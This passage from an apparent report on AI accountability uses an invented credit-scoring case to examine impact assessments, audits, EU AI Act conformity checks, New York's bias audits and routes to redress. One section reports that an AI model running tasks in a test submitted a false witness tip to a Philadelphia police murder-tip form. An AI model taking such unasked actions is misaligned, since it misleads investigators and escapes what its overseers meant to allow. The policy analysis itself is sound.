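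The bank could define its main impact as a difference in refusal rates between men and women, measure it accurately and find almost none. But the refused customer's employment history was wrong, and the customer lost a house while the bank took two months to reply. The assessment covers neither problem, so the supervisor reads that the system has little impact, which is correct by the bank's definition. Canada limits this problem by giving every department the same questionnaire, though the government both wrote the questions and runs the systems.

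One reply is that outsiders can challenge a poor choice of impacts if they can read the assessment. Some evidence for this comes from Canada, where the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes an immigration and refugee lawyer who uses the published assessments to understand how algorithms affect decisions about clients. This is one lawyer's experience, but it shows that an assessment can be useful to someone outside the department that wrote it.

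Publishing an assessment helps less if nobody has to respond to objections. The lawyer can learn which impacts a department considered, but cannot make it add another. Under the AI Act, the bank's customer can do even less. Public authorities must generally include a summary of their assessment in an EU database, but the bank sends its assessment only to the supervisor, so the customer can't see that delay is missing from the list of impacts or object to the omission.

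The bank could remedy this voluntarily by publishing the list of harms and inviting borrowers' groups to comment before it starts using the system. It could also compare the list with the complaints it receives each year. If, for example, 40 out of 100 complaints concerned delay or wrong data and the assessment mentioned neither, the bank would have good reason to rewrite the assessment. If it didn't, the supervisor could reasonably ask for an explanation.

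## Auditing the system

A supervisor who reads the bank's impact assessment and logs sees only what the bank and the software firm wrote down. An audit tests whether those records are accurate and whether the companies met their duties. The auditor may rerun old decisions, submit invented applications or interview loan officers, and compares the findings with a law, a contract or the company's own policy. How much an audit achieves depends on what the auditor can see, who pays for the work and what happens if the system fails the audit.

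### An internal audit in five stages

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), written mostly by Google employees, sets out a procedure for companies to audit their own AI systems. Its stages are scoping, mapping, collecting artefacts (the documents that a project produces), testing and reflection. The procedure borrows from aerospace, medical devices and finance, where auditors rely on long document trails. Raji and colleagues describe the work as necessarily "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and want companies to finish it before launch, when they can still abandon the product.

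Suppose the bank's internal auditors follow this procedure before the bank switches to version 5 of the scoring system, and the purchase contract requires the software firm to cooperate. The findings below are invented.

In the scoping stage, the auditors decide what the audit should examine. The product team gives them a description of the system's purpose and the principles it should follow. The auditors then write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment, which rates the possible harms. They do little work on the system itself at this stage. After reading about failures of similar products, the bank's auditors might focus on applicants with short or interrupted employment histories.

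In the mapping stage, the auditors establish who did what by listing the people involved, drawing a diagram of the system, reviewing its history and interviewing the staff. They also start a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering that lists the ways a design could fail and the consequences of each. In the loan case, an interview might reveal that a bank employee converts employment histories from years to months by hand before the model receives them, a step that no document mentions. A mistake in this step could turn seven years into seven months.

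Next, the auditors use a checklist to collect the project's documents. These include a datasheet, which describes where the training data came from, and a model card, which describes the model's intended use and how well it works for different groups. If a document is missing, the auditors can write it themselves or require the team to write it. For example, if the firm had a model card for version 4 but none for version 5, the auditors would ask for one before going on.

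Auditors do most of the practical work in the testing stage, when they choose inputs that could make the system fail in the ways they have listed. The bank's auditors could submit 200 pairs of applications, identical except for a six-month gap for parental leave in one of each pair. If the gap turned an approval into a refusal in 30 pairs, the auditors would enter this in a risk chart, which combines the likelihood of each failure with its severity.

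In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the principles from the scoping stage and agree on a repair plan with the engineers. They also collect the documents in a single file and write a summary report. The bank could then delay version 5 until the firm retrains it, or reject it. Raji and colleagues illustrate both outcomes with imaginary clients. A photo booth that detects smiles could go ahead after training on more varied faces, while a tool that screens families for child abuse might have to be cancelled.

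The procedure doesn't specify how large a difference is acceptable. Thirty pairs out of 200 seems high, but the auditors need a threshold to tell the engineers when they have fixed the problem. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that AI ethics has no established thresholds. They also demonstrate the procedure only on the imaginary clients, so the paper offers a well-designed method but no evidence that companies using it cause less harm.

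### Inside and outside auditors

An audit can also come from a company that the bank hires, or from someone with no financial tie to the bank.

| | Internal auditor | Contracted auditor | Fully independent auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loan case | The bank's internal audit department | An audit company that the bank hires | The financial supervisor, or researchers whom the bank does not pay |
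| Access | Wide inside the bank, but limited at the software firm | Whatever the contract allows | Legal powers for the supervisor, often only the system's outputs for researchers |
| Independence | Works for the bank | Depends on the bank for its fee and perhaps its next contract | No financial tie |
| Consequence | Management can delay or stop the system | The bank decides, unless a law or contract requires something | The supervisor can order changes or impose fines, and researchers can publish |

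Auditors with the best access are often the least independent. According to Raji and colleagues, outside auditors usually cannot see training data or earlier versions of a model, because companies protect them as trade secrets. Outsiders can still learn a lot without them. One outside study found that commercial facial analysis systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The companies could have found this before release, but it became public because outsiders tested for it.

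An internal audit is not enough for accountability, because the bank would be answering only to itself. Raji and colleagues say that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit, and expect outside checks to complement the internal ones. The bank's audit would support both kinds of check if the supervisor could read the full report and repeat some of the tests, such as the one using the 200 pairs of applications.

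### Why the software firm checks its own product

Before a provider can sell a high-risk system in the EU, someone must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. Article 43 determines who does it. For credit scoring and most other listed uses, the provider does it alone, through a procedure called internal control. The software firm has to:

1. verify that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements
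2. examine the technical documentation to assess whether the scoring system complies
3. verify that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation

The firm then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. No outsider has to read the file before the first sale. Providers of biometric systems can use internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards or equivalent EU specifications; otherwise they need a notified body. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the usual assessment for those products, which often involves a notified body.

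Internal control is less independent than the HLEG had wanted for systems that affect fundamental rights. In recital 125, the legislators explained that they limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers have experience mainly with product safety, and these systems carry different risks. An expert who can test a pacemaker, for example, may not know how to assess a credit score. The EU had also recently had too few notified bodies to assess all the products covered by its medical device law, which was partly why it had to extend that law's deadlines in 2023.

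Cost is another reason. An outside assessment costing €60,000 (an invented figure) would take 0.3 per cent of a firm's annual turnover if that turnover were €20 million, but 20 per cent for a start-up turning over €300,000. Outside assessors would also have no agreed test to apply until the standards bodies finish their work.

The main argument against internal control is that the firm loses sales if it fails its own product. Even an honest firm may miss a fault, because the people who overlooked it during development may also do the checking. Authorities can inspect the system later, and the Act gives them access to the training data and, if necessary, the source code. But by then the bank may have refused thousands of applicants.

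The shortage of auditors justifies delaying an audit requirement, but it is a weak reason for a permanent exemption, since auditors cannot gain experience if nobody has to hire them. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) mentions this duty and says that the quality management systems in the AI Act appear to be "a kind of audit". That description is generous, because a provider of a credit-scoring system both writes the procedures and checks them.

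Article 43 lets the Commission extend outside assessment to other listed uses after considering how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies. The Commission will struggle to judge how well internal control works if outsiders never repeat the assessments. A reasonable compromise would be for outside auditors to re-examine one in 20 self-assessed systems each year, chosen at random. This would take far fewer auditors than checking every system, and every provider would know that its system could be chosen.

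### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires outside audits of AI used in hiring. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it in July 2023. According to the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion decisions unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

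An independent auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The auditor then compares the groups using an impact ratio:

Impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a tool selects 600 of 1,000 men and 420 of 1,000 women. The selection rates are 0.60 and 0.42, so the women's impact ratio is 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, so a ratio of 0.70 would deserve investigation. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and the employer can publish the result and keep using the tool unless another law prevents it.

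For tools that score candidates, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median, which may not match how the employer uses the scores. Suppose half the men and half the women score above the median, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. If the employer interviews only the highest scorers, who include 10 per cent of the men and 6 per cent of the women, the ratio for interviews is 0.6. An audit of the bank's scoring system should therefore use the bank's actual minimum score.

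### What 391 employers published

In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers to test compliance (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students spent up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
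| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The study cannot show whether the others broke the law, because an employer with no published audit may not have needed one. DCWP's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers use the same software alongside an interview, and one gives the software's score 51 per cent of the weight while the other gives it 49 per cent. Only the first needs an audit, but outsiders cannot see the weights, so they cannot tell which employer that is.

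Employers therefore decide for themselves whether the law applies. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where the public cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer published an audit with a disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool. Enforcement relied on complaints, but a job seeker who doesn't know that an employer uses a tool cannot complain about it.

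The study may also have missed some compliance. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent to applicants afterwards. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates and may not represent other employers.

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish. A poor ratio could help someone sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit could cost more than the law's maximum fine of $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. According to Wright and colleagues, auditors interviewed for a companion study had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. This is consistent with employers withholding bad results, but it does not prove that they did.

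A better rule would require every large employer to declare each year whether it uses such a tool and to justify any exemption it claims. DCWP could then count the missing declarations and investigate a sample of the exemptions. The EU avoids part of this problem for credit scoring because providers cannot exempt it.

### What the audits left out

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers 116 bias audits, all the researchers could find up to early November 2024. Of these, 53 per cent contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the few low ratios in the earlier study, since an audit can contain dozens of ratios and a single low one is enough to count it towards the 53 per cent. The later study also included many more audits.

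In 83 per cent of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group and that the tool selected either none or all of them. In the example of the 1,000 men and 1,000 women, suppose there were another 500 applicants of unknown sex:

- If all 500 were women and the tool selected none of them, the women's selection rate would be 420 ÷ 1,500 = 0.28, and their impact ratio would be 0.28 ÷ 0.60 = 0.47.
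- If all 500 were women and the tool selected all of them, the rate would be 920 ÷ 1,500 = 0.61, and the ratio would be 1.02.

The true ratio could therefore be much lower than the published 0.70, or there could be no disadvantage at all. Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the real audits that reported how much data was missing, and found that 70 per cent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. When they replaced the method's deliberately extreme assumption with the assumption that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

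Some audits contained little information about the employer's own decisions. The rules let employers combine their data with data from other employers using the same tool, and readers often could not tell how much came from the employer that posted the audit. When there is too little real data, auditors may use test data. Sixteen per cent of audit reports did so, and some used randomly generated scores. Random scores tend to make all groups look equal, regardless of how the tool treats real people.

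One auditor also labelled tools as "passed" even when demographic data was missing for most applicants. The researchers found no published audit by this company in which a tool failed. A bank that receives such a label from its software supplier should ask for the number of applicants in each demographic group and the number whose group was unknown.

### The Comptroller's audit and what followed

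In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. DCWP could have consulted the city's technology office but had not done so.

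The Comptroller's staff also made test calls to the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached DCWP. The number of complaints is therefore a poor measure of how many employers follow the law. DCWP agreed to most of the recommendations, which included directing complaints properly, training staff and asking employers to demonstrate their tools.

DCWP has become tougher since then. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes the appointment of Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) told companies to expect more aggressive and sophisticated enforcement and noted that the agency had more money and staff.

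The rules have changed less. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. The consumer protection part of DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), where changes to the bias audit rule would appear, plans new rules on hidden fees and subscriptions but none on hiring tools. More staff will help DCWP catch employers that publish defective audits, but employers that publish nothing will be harder to catch as long as they can decide that the law does not apply to them.

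Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 and requires employers to notify people when using it (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Unlike New York's Local Law 144, the Illinois law makes a discriminatory result a violation in itself, but it is harder to enforce without the kind of measurements that New York requires. A law for lenders could combine the two by requiring an audit and setting a ratio below which the lender must justify or change its system.

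### What an auditor needs to see

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that New York's rules leave auditors to work out how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Access is difficult because most employers lease their tools, and usually neither the employer nor its auditor can see the supplier's training data. The bank in the loan case has the same problem.

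The access an auditor needs depends on the question:

- To find out whether the system treats similar applicants differently, the auditor can submit invented applications and compare the scores.
- To find out whether the bank refuses one group more often, the auditor needs real decisions and information about the applicants' groups.
- To find out why the system disadvantages a group, the auditor usually needs the model and its training data.
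- To find out whether human oversight works, the auditor needs to talk to loan officers and see how often they overrule the score.

An audit report should state what access the auditor had. If a bank only let the auditor submit invented applications to its scoring system, the auditor could truthfully report no problem with the scores even if the bank's minimum score excluded far more applicants from one group than another.

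Access is even more contentious for the most capable general-purpose models, because developers keep many details secret for commercial and security reasons. In 2025 California legislators dropped a requirement for large developers to have annual independent audits from 2030 from the bill SB 53 before passing it. The EU's code of practice requires developers that have signed its safety chapter to have outside experts evaluate their most capable models, with some exceptions. Such an evaluation tests what a model can do, which is narrower than checking whether the company follows its own safety rules.

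Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues made a broader proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing* in January 2026. Auditors would have secure access to confidential information and check both the models and the company's practices. The proposal has four levels of assurance, from an audit over a limited period to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. These levels would help readers judge how much to trust a favourable report. The auditors would still need the company's consent or a law requiring it to give them access.

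### Proving a check without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI audits in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*. In their main example, a financial institution shows an auditor that its credit risk scores came from an approved model, but keeps the model secret. For the loan case, the procedure would be roughly as follows:

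1. The software firm computes a digital fingerprint of the approved model and gives it to the auditor. Any change to the model would change the fingerprint.
2. The auditor and the firm agree on a set of approved test applications, which also gets a fingerprint.
3. The firm runs the model on one of these applications and generates a proof that the fingerprinted model produced the score.
4. The auditor checks the proof with a verification key, without seeing the model's internal values.

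The firm proves that it knows a secret *w* for which *C(x, w) = y*. Here *C* is the calculation, *x* is the information the auditor can see, *w* includes the model's internal values, and *y* is the result.

Scaramuzza and colleagues tested this on a small neural network for credit data with about 7,800 parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Creating a proof took about 0.7 seconds and checking it about 0.15 seconds. That is fast enough to investigate a disputed refusal, but around 100,000 times slower than calculating the score normally. To reduce computation, a firm could prove only a random sample of its decisions, but the sample must be large enough. If the firm proved one decision in a thousand, there would be a 74 per cent chance that a batch of 300 decisions contained no proof.

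The most serious limitation is that the proof applies to the fingerprinted model, which may not be the one the bank is using. A dishonest bank could generate proofs with the approved model and run another for real customers. Similarly, Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to reduce emissions when they detected a test. Scaramuzza and colleagues recommend adding technology to verify which model is running.

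The proof also uses less precise versions of the model's numbers, which can introduce an error of up to about 0.1 per cent. For a score of around 600, that is 0.6 points, enough to matter to a customer right at the minimum. A correct calculation can still lead to a wrong decision. If the bank enters seven months of employment instead of seven years, the proof will still show that the approved model calculated the low score correctly. Researchers have developed related methods for proving fairness statistics, but someone still has to choose the statistic and check the data. For the bank, zero-knowledge proofs would be most useful when the firm refuses to show its model to an auditor who needs to confirm which version produced a score.

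### Who audits the auditors?

A bank that hires an auditor needs a way to tell whether the auditor is competent. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in July 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. The requirements cover areas such as auditors' expertise, impartiality and how long an audit should take. National accreditation bodies can use them to check the certifiers.

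Accreditation makes a certificate more credible, but the certificate still covers only how a company manages its AI. An accredited certifier could correctly approve the software firm's procedures without measuring whether the credit score disadvantages women. Audits under Local Law 144 do measure results, but the city has no comparable system for accrediting the auditors.

Competent auditors may still hesitate to criticise a client who pays them. The Digital Services Act limits this conflict of interest for online platforms. An auditor must not have sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months and must not audit it for more than ten years in a row. The Act also bans fees that depend on the audit's result, but it still lets the platform choose its auditor.

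The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully than those whom factories chose and paid themselves, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it is hard to say which mattered most. Fairness is also harder to measure than pollution, but an impact ratio is a simple calculation that a second auditor can repeat with the same data. A financial supervisor could therefore use much the same system for credit scoring by assigning the auditors, charging banks a fixed fee and having someone repeat one audit in ten.

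## Reporting failures and giving redress

An auditor may find a fault in the scoring system only after the bank has used it to refuse thousands of loans. The software firm may then have to report the fault to an authority, and the refused customers may want a new decision or compensation. EU law treats reporting and redress separately, so a company can meet every reporting duty without telling the people it harmed.

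### What counts as a serious incident

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. Article 3(49), which the European Commission (2025) quotes in its draft guidance on reporting, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four results:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
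- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The third result matters most for a lender, and it is the only one that the definition does not limit to serious cases. The GDPR protects a fundamental right and requires accurate data, so if the definition is read literally, one wrong employment history could be a serious incident. The draft guidance would avoid this by covering only breaches that significantly interfere with fundamental rights on a large scale. That would spare authorities many trivial reports, but a firm that found 30 wrongly refused applicants would still have to guess whether that counts as large scale.

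DLA Piper (2025) describes broad industry criticism of the definition's vague terms. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) had already noted that the threshold was difficult to apply uniformly. The Commission was supposed to settle such questions by August 2025 but published only a draft that September. The final version had still not been published when the Future of Privacy Forum, a research organisation, updated *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* after the Digital Omnibus.

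Latham & Watkins explains that in sectors with equivalent reporting rules, such as critical infrastructure, Article 73 requires providers to report only breaches of fundamental rights. They report other incidents under their sector's rules.

### Fifteen days from when?

The deadline depends on the harm. According to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report:

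- within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", which is broadly a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states
- within 10 days for a death
- within 15 days for any other serious incident

These are outer limits, and the provider must report immediately once it establishes that the system caused the incident or was reasonably likely to have caused it. If it does not yet have all the facts, it can send an incomplete report first.

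The period runs from the day "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. Suppose that on 6 March 2028 an analyst at the bank discovers that the scoring system rejects most applicants who have taken parental leave. If the period starts when the bank becomes aware, the report is due by 21 March, even if the bank waits ten days before telling the firm. But "where applicable" might refer only to cases in which the bank has to report the incident itself. The two companies can avoid the problem by requiring the bank, in their contract, to tell the firm within one working day.

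Under Article 26, the bank must in any case immediately inform the firm, and then the authority. If the bank cannot reach the firm, it takes over the firm's reporting duties. Freshfields notes that under the draft guidance, a firm also counts as unreachable if it does not answer within 24 hours.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, which will not include credit scoring until December 2027.

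### Corrective action and whistle-blowers

After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action, such as repairing the system, withdrawing it from sale or disabling it. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the report. If the incident involves fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the public bodies that protect them, such as equality bodies.

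The provider must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An engineer who finds the parental leave problem might immediately retrain the model and overwrite the faulty version. The firm should keep a complete copy of that version, since refused customers may also need it as evidence. It can then stop the harm quickly by asking the bank to suspend the system.

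Article 73 does not require anyone to inform the people affected. The firm would report to the authority, the authority would notify the Commission, and the applicants who had taken parental leave might never learn why the bank refused them. By contrast, under the GDPR, an organisation must normally tell people directly if a leak of personal data creates a high risk for them.

Some incidents will come to light only because an employee reports them. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistle-blower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive protects workers, contractors and former staff who had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true. They can report to an authority without first complaining to their employer.

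If an engineer reported the parental leave problem to the authority and the firm dismissed them two weeks later, the engineer would have to show in court only that they made the report and then lost their job. The firm would have to prove that it dismissed them for another reason. This rule helps the engineer because employers rarely put a retaliatory motive in writing. Companies with fewer than 50 workers generally do not need an internal reporting channel, so in a 12-person firm the authority may be the engineer's only formal option.

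### Incidents involving the most capable models

Article 55 separately requires makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the most capable category, to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The EU's code of practice sets deadlines for the companies that have signed its safety chapter. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the same periods of 2 days for disruption to infrastructure, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm, plus 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work). These companies must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

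California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers that fail to report can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

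The Californian definition is much narrower than the European one. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model if someone is injured or killed. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and does not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Discrimination against thousands of borrowers would not qualify. SB 53's protection for whistle-blowers is also narrow. It mainly covers employees who work on these severe risks, so a colleague who noticed that a model was unfair to borrowers would need to rely on other laws.

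### The false tip in Philadelphia

An incident in July 2026 shows how much can fall outside all these rules. The AI company Anthropic was running a test in which one of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, invented and performed tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the form as if it were a witness who recalled seeing someone near the scene, and submitted it.

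Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit "anything destructive". These instructions did not rule out submitting forms, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic wrote that this and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact".

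The model submitted the tip on 18 July. Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September, told the police on 7 October, and published its report on 9 October. The police called the delay unacceptable.

None of the three reporting regimes appears to have required Anthropic to report. Article 2 of the AI Act, reproduced by Osborne Clarke, covers any provider that places AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, even if the provider is based elsewhere. But Article 73 requires a report to the member state where the incident occurred, and this incident occurred in Pennsylvania. The system was also not performing a high-risk task, and an unread tip does not fit any of the four kinds of harm. The EU code's reporting scheme would probably not cover the incident either, because it caused no serious harm, even if Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, counted as having systemic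 risk. The incident also does not fit SB 53's definition, because nobody was injured and the model did not deceive its developer.

If the same events had instead taken place in an EU country after December 2027 and involved a high-risk system, the reporting period would probably have started on 28 September, when the company became aware of the tip.

| Invented result of the false tip | Latest date for the report | Would a report on 7 October be in time? |
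|---|---|---|
| The tip stays in the spam folder | No duty to report | Not applicable |
| Police arrest the wrong person, in breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 13 October | Yes |
| Someone dies | 8 October | Yes, by one day |
| A widespread infringement | 30 September | No |

Even the reports made within the outer limit might be late, because the provider must report immediately once it has established a likely causal link. Anthropic said it told the police as soon as its technical review was complete, but Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) points out that the company had stopped the test on the day it found the tip. An authority could reasonably ask what the company still had to establish after that. Under Article 73, the report would also have gone to a market surveillance authority, so the police might have heard nothing.

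The larger problem is that none of these deadlines covers the 72 days. A deadline that runs from when a company becomes aware of an incident gives it no reason to look for one. Searching can also take a lot of work. In September, Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it had not found a January case of unauthorised access until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 test transcripts, had missed the case, and it then searched about 481 million.

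Counting the reporting deadline from the day of the incident would be too harsh, because it could penalise a company for searching old records and publishing what it found. A better rule would set a deadline for checking the records. For example, it could require companies to review an agent's actions within seven days if the agent can submit forms on other people's websites. The company would then have found the false tip in July.

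### The refused customer's options

The customer in the loan case can object to the refusal even if no serious incident has occurred. The bank had recorded seven months of employment instead of seven years, and the loan officer confirmed the low score within a minute. EU law gives the customer several routes to redress, each with its own conditions.

| Route | Main condition | What the customer can get | Start date |
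|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the bank under consumer credit law | A consumer loan and an automated assessment | An explanation and a review by a person | 20 November 2026 |
| GDPR, access and correction | The bank holds the customer's personal data | A copy of the data and correction of errors | May 2018 |
| GDPR Article 22 | A decision based solely on automated processing | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | May 2018 |
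| AI Act Article 85 | Grounds to think that someone has broken the Act | An authority takes the complaint into account | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act Article 86 | A high-risk system and a significant effect | An explanation | 2 August 2026, but probably December 2027 for credit scoring |
| Discrimination law | Facts that suggest discrimination on a protected ground | Compensation or an order to stop | Varies by country |

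Complaining to the bank is the obvious first step, and it has recently become more useful. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not ordinary mortgages. If a lender assesses creditworthiness by automated processing, the customer can ask for an explanation, give their own view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. These rights apply even if a loan officer took part. Member states had to apply the rules from 20 November 2026, so customers in countries that are late may have to wait for the national law.

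The customer should also request a copy of their data under the GDPR. The bank normally has one month to reply, and the copy should reveal the wrong employment history, which the bank must then correct. The bank would still not have to grant the loan, but a new application or a review would at least use the correct information.

### When a credit score is itself a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. A bank that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the customer obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

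Lenders could seemingly avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each result. The EU's Court of Justice limited this workaround in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and the agency replied that it only supplied information and the lender made the decision.

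The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case. Without this ruling, the agency would have had no duty to explain the score to the applicant, even though the lender could not explain it.

In the loan case, the bank runs the scoring system itself, so the ruling does not fit exactly, but its reasoning makes it hard for the bank to argue that a loan officer who confirms a refusal in a minute made the decision. The rate at which officers overrule the score would be useful evidence. If they approved three of every 1,000 applicants below the minimum score, the bank would clearly draw strongly on the score. If they approved 300, the bank would have a good argument that people made the decisions.

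An attentive officer who spends half an hour on the application but sees the same wrong employment history may also refuse it. The bank can then argue more strongly that Article 22 does not apply, although the customer has suffered the same mistake. The Consumer Credit Directive largely closes this gap for consumer loans because it also covers partly automated assessments.

### How much the bank has to explain

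For decisions under Article 22, the GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the Court of Justice explained what this means in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment suggested that the customer might not pay.

The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. A complicated formula or a description of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand either. Telling the person how different data would have changed the result may be a suitable method. For example, the bank could write that seven months of employment produced a score of 588, below the minimum of 600, and that seven years would have produced 641. The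 customer could check the seven months against a contract or payslip.

The court also ruled that a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. The software firm's trade secrets therefore don't automatically defeat the customer's request. But the customer may still have to start legal proceedings before anyone weighs those interests, which is a lot of effort over a loan and harder still to justify over a €10 phone contract.

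### The AI Act's two rights

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. A consumer group could complain about the scoring system even if the bank had never refused one of its members. The authority need only take such complaints "into account" in its work, according to the text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*.

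A complaint under the GDPR gives the customer stronger rights than one under Article 85 of the AI Act. The data protection authority must investigate a GDPR complaint to an appropriate extent and report on progress or the outcome within three months. If the authority does nothing, the customer can go to court. Article 85 sets no such deadline and gives no specific right to a result.

Some countries may have no authority ready to receive the complaint. Shortly before the August 2026 deadline, Data Protection Report (2026) stated that most member states were not on track to set up their market surveillance authorities in time. A bank's customer may be better off than most, because the existing financial supervisor will normally act as the market surveillance authority.

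The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A deployer such as a bank would have to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The conditions are easier to meet than those in Article 22 of the GDPR in one respect, because the right applies even if a human helped make the decision.

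BEUC (2026), a European federation of consumer organisations that campaigned for the right to an explanation, argues that explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. By that standard, a bank could not write only that it had considered "several factors". But Article 86 sets no deadline for giving an explanation.

Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law provides the right. For a consumer loan, the Consumer Credit Directive now gives the customer a right to an explanation and a review, so Article 86 may add little. It will be more useful to people who have no equivalent right under a sector law, such as a job applicant rejected by a manager who relied partly on an AI ranking.

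### Proving discrimination

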